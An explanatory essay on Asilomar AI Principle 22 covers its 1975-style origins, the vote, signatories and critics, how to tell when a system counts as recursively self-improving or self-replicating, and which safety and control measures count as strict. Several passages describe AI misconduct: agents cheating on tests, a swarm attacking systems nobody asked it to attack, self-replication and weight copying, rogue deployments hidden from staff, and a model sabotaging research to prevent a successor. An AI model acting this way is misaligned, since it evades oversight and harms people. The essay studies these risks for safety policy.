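# Asilomar Principle 22: strict safety and control for self-improving AI

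## What the principle says, how it was written and who signed it

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted AI researchers, company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers. Principle 22 appears among the "Longer-term Issues" under the heading "Recursive Self-Improvement". It calls for strict safety and control measures on any AI system designed to improve or copy itself repeatedly, if this could rapidly increase the quality or number of such systems.

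### The sentence and its terms

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) requires "strict safety and control measures" for "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate in a manner that ...". It does not ban building these systems, define "strict", or specify who should impose or check the measures. Unlike Principle 21, which calls for the effort put into reducing a risk to match its expected impact, Principle 22 requires strict measures for any system that fits the description.

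Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better version of itself, or a better successor, which then does the same, and so on. A chess program that gets stronger with practice improves itself, but the practice does not make it better at designing chess programs. In recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at improving AI, so the gains from one round can carry over into the next. The idea was already old by 2017. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traced the goal of self-improving software back to the beginnings of computer science, surveyed its types, and analysed the limits on computation that might constrain the process.

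How fast such a loop runs depends on how hard each round of improvement is. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years. If each round instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the loop completes only four rounds in fifteen years.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for rapid self-improvement in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". It would end in what later writers call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The explosion is a hypothesis, and a reader can accept Principle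 22 without believing it, since the principle only requires that a design *could* lead to rapid growth for its safeguards to apply.

An AI system self-replicates if it makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. The copies don't need to be smarter than the original. If every system makes one copy a day, and there are enough computers to run them, one system becomes 1,024 after ten days and more than a million after twenty. In the principle, "quantity" fits self-replication and "quality" fits self-improvement.

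### The conference and the vote

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the institute, followed by a conference from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. The workshop included a panel on recursive self-improvement titled "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" ("takeoff" is the field's word for the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it). So the organisers treated how fast self-improvement would be, and whether it would happen at all, as an open question the same week they put a principle about it to the vote.

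The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. Well before the meeting, the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a first set of principles. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and took a heavily revised list to Asilomar. Small groups there worked through the list and produced some new principles, better versions of others and, in several cases, rival versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

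The blogger Scott Alexander describes a lunch session in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Each table was to discuss the principles, perhaps change the wording, and decide which ones to support. Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch a roomful of geniuses debate them. He heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows", but a Harvard philosophy professor led his own table calmly through the reasoning behind each proposal.

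It is much harder to find out what the attendees thought of Principle 22 in particular. The institute mentions rival versions without printing them. Alexander does not discuss the principle, and he explains that conference policy discouraged reports of who said what. In Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, the philosopher Patrick Lin comments on eight of the principles, including 21 and 23 but not 22. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists fourteen follow-up articles on topics such as privacy, income inequality and arms races, but none has recursive self-improvement in its title. None of these accounts records an earlier wording that could help clarify what "designed to" or "strict" means here.

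Published figures for attendance, which determines how many people could vote, range from "more than 100" to over 1,000. The larger figure, from *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critical study of the principles, is wrong. The caption to the group photograph that Conn published lists 157 people, including sixteen who were absent when the picture was taken. It omits Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, who gave a talk on the Saturday, so about 160 is a reasonable estimate. If all of them answered the final survey, a principle needed the support of a little over 140 people.

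The voters were few and the organisers had picked them, so the vote cannot show what AI researchers in general thought in 2017, still less what the public thought. The institute reports the 90% threshold but not the tallies, so readers cannot tell whether Principle 22 barely passed or passed easily, or how many people answered. A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone objects to, which may be one reason so many of the principles are vague.

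The vote still matters because the guests disagreed about superintelligence. According to Slate Star Codex, they included many prestigious researchers who had publicly doubted that it was a real concern. They also included people from Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Baidu and OpenAI. If nine in ten of these guests backed the principle, then the demand for strict measures was acceptable to many people who did not expect an intelligence explosion. The conditional wording probably helped, because someone who thinks rapid self-improvement is impossible can agree that it should be strictly controlled without changing their view.

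Alexander is wary of reading too much into this sort of agreement. He writes that the conference did a great job of making everyone aware that everyone valued research on AI goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He is describing the event as a whole, but his caution applies to the survey too.

### The signatures

After the conference, the institute put the list online as an open letter and invited signatures. The page is now dated 11 August 2017, but the letter must have been published earlier, because the technology news site GeekWire quoted the principles in January, when more than 800 people had signed. By 31 January more than 1,500 had signed, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017), whose three co-founders had all spoken at the conference.

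Two larger counts are in circulation, and both appear on the Future of Life Institute's page. A line of text there lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, for a total of 3,542, while the counter at the top shows 5,720. The line of text is older. A later breakdown of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others matches the counter. Anyone can sign through a form on the page, and fewer than a third of the signatories are AI or robotics researchers, so the total measures goodwill more than expert opinion.

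A few of the names matter more than the total to a reader who wants to hold companies to the principle. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which reports that the state had adopted legislation supporting the principles, names Hassabis and Elon Musk among the signatories and claims the support of research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and later founded the AI company xAI. Published lists of notable signatories also include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2017. By 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning, *Statement on AI Risk*, Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman were the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively.

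It is less clear whether Altman signed. He was at Asilomar, where the programme lists him on a panel about AI and law, but attending doesn't show that he signed. Only his name on the institute's full list of signatories would confirm it.

Signatories endorsed all 23 principles at once and could not accept or reject Principle 22 separately, so a signature is weaker evidence of support for it than the conference vote was. Signing was also not binding. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". They set up no body to monitor compliance and no penalty for falling short. Lin, who signed, told Conn that he saw the list as a kind of "meta-analysis" of proposals that Stanford, the White House and others had already put out, and that it would take work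 to clarify. He thought that principles were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

### How people received it

Early press coverage was friendly and a little amused. GeekWire described most of the list as common-sense caution, but quoted Principles 22 and 23 in full and said they sounded as if they could inspire science-fiction plots. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reproduces a passage in which Lin told Gizmodo that the conference had tried to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

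Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, made one of the more pointed complaints about them. As a scientist, he agreed with Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. But he told the Future of Life Institute that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI, and that this distracted from bigger and nearer problems, such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, who had written the 2015 survey of self-improving software, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where researchers routinely assume the worst case. In his view, little is lost if AI turns out weaker than feared.

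Weld did not mention Principle 22, but his worry about limited attention applies to it too, since hardly anyone in 2017 had a system it could cover. The principle places little burden on anyone until then, however, because its duty begins only when someone designs such a system. His complaint is therefore stronger against the prominence of the long-term principles as a group than against this one.

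Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had written on the safety and ethics of AI, refused to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that the principles did not call for developers to disclose what every advanced AI system was for and how it worked. Principles 7 and 8 call for transparency about the causes of harm and about AI in court decisions, which he considered far too narrow. He argued that the actions of advanced AI would often be too complex and subtle for people to notice, so without this disclosure the public could not know how AI affected them and would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably.

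He expected two objections. To the worry that openness would teach bad actors how to build dangerous AI, he replied that their real obstacle would be a lack of data, and that governments could detect large systems by their use of processors, bandwidth and electricity. To the worry about competitive advantage, he replied that the stakes for humanity were higher. The first reply relies on a 2017 view that algorithms give a lead of only a year or so, and it is less convincing for systems that might improve themselves quickly, where a year could matter a great deal. His main point is still directly relevant to Principle 22, because if a developer alone decides whether its measures are strict, and outsiders cannot see them, nobody else can tell whether it has kept to the principle.

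Hibbard had attended the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but was not invited to Asilomar, where he thought he or his co-authors could have argued for a transparency principle. Blue and Hogan criticise this kind of exclusion more generally. In their view, the organisers borrowed a model from the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, in which invited experts define the risks and propose the rules, and the public learns of the outcome afterwards. They argue that the principles promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a central aim of present policy, and so drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. They also argue that the process shut out the public, including the groups that suffer most from those harms, and strengthened industry's power, since many of the people setting the terms stood to profit from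 the technology. Finally, they find the principles vague, as a group of German scientists had in 2018.

Some of Blue and Hogan's details do not hold up. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those conspicuously absent, but the caption that Conn published places her in the seated row. Another critic, Kate Crawford, spoke on the same panel as Altman. Blue and Hogan also write that much of the programme dealt with ways to get around regulation. That does not fit a morning on how to update laws and treaties, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Slate Star Codex reports that talk of a race towards superintelligence led people to see a need for domestic regulation and international cooperation.

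The criticism about the public still holds after these corrections, and it is stronger because about 160 invited people wrote the rules, not a thousand. Musk was one of the conference's sponsors and also spoke there. After the list was published, anyone could sign it or join the institute's online discussion, but outsiders had no procedure for changing the wording.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short profile of its work, describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only" and argues that meetings of experts from industry, academia and different parts of the world "can significantly improve common understanding". This argument has some merit for Principle 22. In 2017 few people outside the field had heard of recursive self-improvement, and the agreement of those who might one day build such systems counted most. But experts of this kind are better qualified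 to judge which designs could get out of control than to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. The gathering was also less international than the institute's defence suggests. Alexander noticed that the guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, and that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whose cooperation they would need to prevent a race.

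## How to tell whether an AI system falls under the principle

Principle 22 applies to a system if its makers designed it to improve or copy itself recursively, and if this could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity. Either self-improvement or self-replication is enough, provided the system was designed for it and the growth could be rapid.

| Question | A narrow reading covers | A broad reading covers |
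|---|---|---|
| Is the system designed to do this? | Systems built for the purpose | Any system able to do it |
| Is the improvement recursive? | A system that builds its successor without people | A system that speeds up the people who build its successor |
| Does it copy itself? | A system that sets up working copies unaided, which can do the same | Any system that starts more instances of itself |
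| Could the growth be rapid? | Growth that keeps getting faster | Any growth much faster than before |

### Purpose or ability

Taken literally, "designed to" refers to purpose. Someone who writes a program that changes its own learning method, tests the result and repeats has designed it to improve itself, even if it never improves. If the ability to self-improve were enough, the principle would cover nearly every strong coding model, including one that a small business uses to fix its website.

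The hardest case is a general-purpose model. Its developer trains it to write code, answer questions and carry out long tasks for customers, then uses many instances of it to develop the next model. On the narrow reading, the principle doesn't apply because nobody designed the model to improve itself, even though it is now doing so.

A better answer is to define the "system" as the model plus the tools, computing power, access to the training code and instructions about what to improve that its developer supplies to produce a successor. The developer combines these for the purpose of making a better model. On this reading, the same model can fall outside the principle when a customer uses it but under it when its developer's research team does. This keeps the word "designed" and closes the loophole, but outsiders can apply it only if they know how a developer uses its models internally.

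A developer's public statements of purpose help show whether its system falls under the principle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a share offering in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. This is his interpretation of a legal document, but if it is right, Anthropic can hardly describe such improvement as a side effect of building a good assistant.

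### One gain or a loop

A single gain can be very large without being recursive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Each run produces one gain and then stops. The gain would become part of a loop if the faster code helped to train the next Claude, and that Claude then found further gains.

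People disagree about how much of the self-improvement process an AI must carry out by itself to count as recursively self-improving. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and writes that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies the term to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. The same article reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

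The broad reading fits the principle's concern with speed, because a loop that includes people can still be fast. But people can also notice mistakes and stop the process, so it matters how much they still do. At Anthropic, people mostly choose the goals. Its researchers collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a colleague had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But these were all moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

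### How fast is "rapidly"?

The principle gives no numerical threshold. One would depend on how much faster each generation of a system does research and how much harder each improvement is than the last. As an invented example, suppose that the first generation takes 12 months to build, and that each generation does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If the work stayed equally hard, the second generation would take 8 months. But the easy improvements tend to come first. If each step is 1.2 times as hard as the last, each generation takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the one before. The times are then 12, 9.6, 7.68 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

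If each step is 1.5 times as hard, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. If it is 1.8 times as hard, each generation takes 1.2 times as long as the last.

| Each step is harder by a factor of | Second generation | Tenth generation | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9.6 months | 1.6 months | 54 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.8 | 14.4 months | 62 months | 312 months |

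Only the top row is an explosion, but in the middle row the system still does research about 58 times as fast after ten further steps as it did at the start. Principle 22 refers to "rapidly increasing" quality, which need not mean that the increase itself speeds up, so the principle arguably covers the middle row too.

In the example, only research takes time. Real developers also wait for chips, electricity, experiments and training runs. If every generation needs a three-month training run that better research cannot shorten, an endless series of generations cannot finish in a finite time. Anthropic makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. As Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck. The example also holds the difficulty factor constant, but a new idea could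 make several later steps easier.

How fast the quantity increases depends on how long the number of copies takes to double. Starting from one copy, daily doubling produces 1,024 copies in ten days, while weekly doubling takes ten weeks.

The word "could" broadens the principle further, because a system can qualify even while experts seriously disagree about whether it will lead to rapid improvement. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a matter of months once AI agents automate AI research, while experts still disagree considerably. The paper is by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models.

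### Thresholds as a measure

The most practical definitions of "rapidly" come from developers' own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its safety framework, the published policy that lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and its planned responses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version effective from July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI automation, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, is the cause.

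A threshold like this avoids the argument about design, because it covers a general-purpose model as soon as the model has the stated effect on research, whatever its makers intended. But it may apply too late. Principle 22 takes effect when a design could lead to rapid growth, and by the time a developer observes a doubling, that growth has already begun. The words "or expect" reduce the delay if the developer forecasts honestly.

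### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The most detailed figures on AI's current share of AI development come from Anthropic. In May 2026 the company traced the authorship of lines merged into its codebase and attributed more than 80% to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

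That caution is justified. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from an eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

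METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast the models themselves improve, which none of these figures measures. Evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

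The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are added. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's tentative guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so Claude does not meet the narrow reading of "recursive".

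Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public having to trust a few insiders, which Hibbard warned about in 2017. The scores also come from well-specified tasks and may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

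Anthropic's account of where it stands has shifted. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic then warned in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9,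 so the difference between 1.97 and 2 should not decide whether anyone takes precautions.

Cotra also estimates how much research labour would have to speed up for the overall pace of progress to double. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she arrives at about ten times, though she calls this very uncertain. This is the difficulty factor in the invented example, and it means that help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the doubled pace. If that help compounds faster than the difficulty, a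 naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

On this evidence, Anthropic's use of Claude to develop the next Claude falls under Principle 22 if "recursive" includes loops with people in them. Progress is already fast enough that nobody can rule out rapid growth. The best remaining argument against applying the principle is that nobody designed Claude to improve itself recursively, but that argument is weak if Anthropic plans to take people out of the loop. Better measurements may not settle the question of speed soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

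### Copies

When a developer starts another instance of a model to serve a customer, the developer has made the copy, not the model. An agent that starts other agents to share a task comes closer to copying itself, and the broad reading would include it. On the narrow reading, a system must gain access to a computer, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) there, and keep the copy running so that the copy can do the same.

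RepliBench, a test of these abilities published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying out the weights, starting the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. The institute tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. But the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models were weaker at passing identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

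Models have become far more capable since then, so the reassuring part of that result is out of date. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running on their own without any person knowing. A self-replicating system would also have to run unnoticed, though the evaluators did not test whether a model could copy its weights.

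A poor score on such a test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 during tests. The review helped evaluators conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but not that its makers intended it. Read literally, Principle 22 would exclude a model that can copy itself if its makers never meant it to. This is a problem because unplanned copying is at least as dangerous as planned copying.

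### Systems that improve themselves unasked

The same gap appears with a system that starts improving itself on its own initiative. Many writers on AI risk have assumed that a capable AI would do this, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that if people have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, so does an AI that is considering building one.

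Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI that gets rewards in training for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. It trains a stronger successor with the same rewards. The successor finds that casting works better and comes to value that instead. It makes more paper clips, but the original now has a powerful rival that wants the metal for something else. Exact copies would not solve the problem if each one cared only about the metal it bent itself.

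Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on whether it first becomes able to improve itself, see the danger, or give a successor the right goals. Salib argues that seeing the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI research and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the right goals. A capable AI would therefore see the risk before it could improve itself safely, and would wait. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it.

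An obvious objection is that competition might lead an AI to improve itself because it expects others to do so. Salib answers that AIs might cooperate more easily than people, because there may be few of them and they may be able to inspect one another's code. A critic could also question whether an AI would care about preserving its present goals, or suggest that it might improve itself in steps small enough to check that each successor still shares them. Salib's argument is strongest for a system with firm goals that it expects to lose, and few people could say with confidence whether today's models are like that.

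The acceleration at Anthropic does not refute Salib, because people there decide to build the next model and assign Claude the work. He explicitly sets aside tool-like systems that people use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own situation, though he calls them a serious danger in their own right. His argument is about what an AI would choose for itself, and it applies much less to systems that people design or direct to improve AI, which are the main concern of Principle 22. If he is right that more capable systems would be reluctant to build a successor, he suggests they might spoil researchers' data or add bugs to their code to prevent one. A developer that relies on AI to build the next model would then have to check that the AI was not sabotaging the work.

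## How to tell whether safety and control measures are strict

Principle 22 doesn't specify any measures, who should judge them, or a penalty for falling short. A developer could therefore review its own work once a year and call that strict without contradicting the text. Anyone applying the principle needs a test from another source, and an earlier meeting at the same conference centre provides a good one.

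### The containment rules of 1975 and 1976

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar to discuss recombinant DNA, which researchers make by splicing together genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily paused the riskiest of these experiments the year before. The participants agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments they judged more dangerous. Containment could be physical, such as safety cabinets and air pressure that kept microbes from drifting out, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few of the most dangerous experiments were too risky to do with the containment available at the time.

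In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health wrote these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and required a minimum level of each for every class of permitted experiment. The top physical level required airlocks, for example. The middle biological level required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria be able to preserve the spliced DNA in conditions like those outside the laboratory.

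Outsiders could check whether laboratories followed these rules. An inspector could see whether a room had an airlock, and a microbiologist could count surviving bacteria. Each institution had a committee to check its facilities, and a laboratory that broke the rules risked its funding. Companies that spent their own money were free to ignore the guidelines, a serious gap. The agency also relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as the feared accidents failed to happen. A strict rule can therefore be relaxed later, as long as the change is based on evidence.

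AI is harder to contain because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas biologists could mostly say in advance which class an experiment belonged to. No test for whether a model will try to escape control is as clear-cut as counting bacteria. But four parts of the 1976 rules carry over to AI (a trigger, a minimum measure, a reviewer and a penalty), and Principle 22 has only the trigger.

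### The German scientists' objection

The Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger et al., 2018) also objects that the principles use many undefined legal terms, and asks who has the right to define them. It argues that the list falls short of the precautionary logic that the world accepts, at least officially, for nuclear war and climate change. That logic requires people to act before a danger becomes irreversible, even if they cannot say how likely it is. The conference needed 90% agreement to adopt a restriction, whereas the paper argues that a precautionary rule would require 90% agreement before anyone could develop the technology.

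They fault Principle 21 because efforts in proportion to a risk can still fail, but they find the wording of Principle 22 "appropriate to the subject". However, they object that it allows work under strict measures on "strong" AI, by which they mean AI that can learn anything and develop by itself, without considering a ban. They concede that someone might ignore even an enforceable ban for the sake of power. Their general objection to undefined terms applies more strongly to Principle 22, because the whole principle depends on the word "strict".

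The best reply is that a broad sentence could win agreement in 2017, while a list of required measures would probably have lost the vote. The biologists of 1975 were regulating experiments they already knew how to do, but the guests at the 2017 conference had no self-improving system to design rules for, and many of them doubted that one would ever exist. This excuses the people who wrote the principle, but it is a poor excuse for a developer in 2026, who has plenty of detailed proposals to choose from.

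### Measures that make outsiders better informed

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), one of the most concrete proposals, sets two deadlines for having safeguards ready. It came from a two-day workshop of 20 people, including researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories. The earlier deadline arrives when a developer would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The later one arrives when agents could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. The paper counts abilities as catastrophic if they are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

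Anthropic may already have passed the earlier deadline. Assuming that halving the staff halves the output, the deadline has passed if AI more than doubles output. Anthropic's own researchers think it does, but METR's survey suggests it may not.

Disclosure is the weakest measure. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only staff use. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before release, so a government could miss everything that happened earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures: how much of a developer's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the developer's AI agents, and how the developer divides its computing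 power.

Disclosure is easy and gives outsiders something to hold a company to, but the company chooses which facts to disclose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, admits this about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Disclosure also doesn't restrain a company, which could truthfully report that it was losing control of its models.

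Developers can test against capability thresholds and commit in advance to act when a model reaches one, which leaves them less room to argue when it does. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code agents write, how long a task they can finish and how useful staff find them, but they propose no metric for their later deadline, because the evidence is too hard to specify in advance. They also call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Tests can also come too late. According to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026), the company disclosed in its share filing that it had previously failed to notice a dramatic acceleration until after it happened.

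### Measures that control the work

Requiring a person to approve each change goes further, because it breaks the fully automatic loop. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But an engineer can approve ten thousand lines of code without understanding them. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, and argue that developers should also understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. Developers should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, and should be able to detect agents that start unauthorised training runs or divert large amounts of computing power. Meeting these requirements would slow development whenever AI could write code faster than people can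 understand it.

Security of the model weights matters because no other safety measure applies once a model is stolen. A thief could use it to build stronger systems without hiring a team of researchers, and a model that copied itself out could go on improving elsewhere. The workshop paper calls for protection against well-funded attackers, insiders and the AI itself, and says this will probably take years. It also says that the spread of AI can do good, by strengthening defences and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. Securing the weights doesn't prevent a company from running a reckless self-improvement loop on its own computers.

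Outside inspection is therefore still needed. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify safety practices and report incidents. He cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. Inspection answers much of Hibbard's complaint that the public would have to trust the developers, but its value depends on what the inspectors may publish. Anthropic also had redaction rights over METR's review of its August report, although METR could disclose whether the company had used them and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It is useful for an inspector to be able to report that something important is missing, but an inspector who could also publish the missing material or stop the work would be much more useful.

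### Slowing down and stopping

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, for two reasons. AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply sped up progress since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been useless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed only to the first step of his plan, embedded evaluators, and not to the other two, which were coordination among democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian ones.

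In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a speed limit on self-improvement to his proposals for law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that over 100 staff are moving to safety work.

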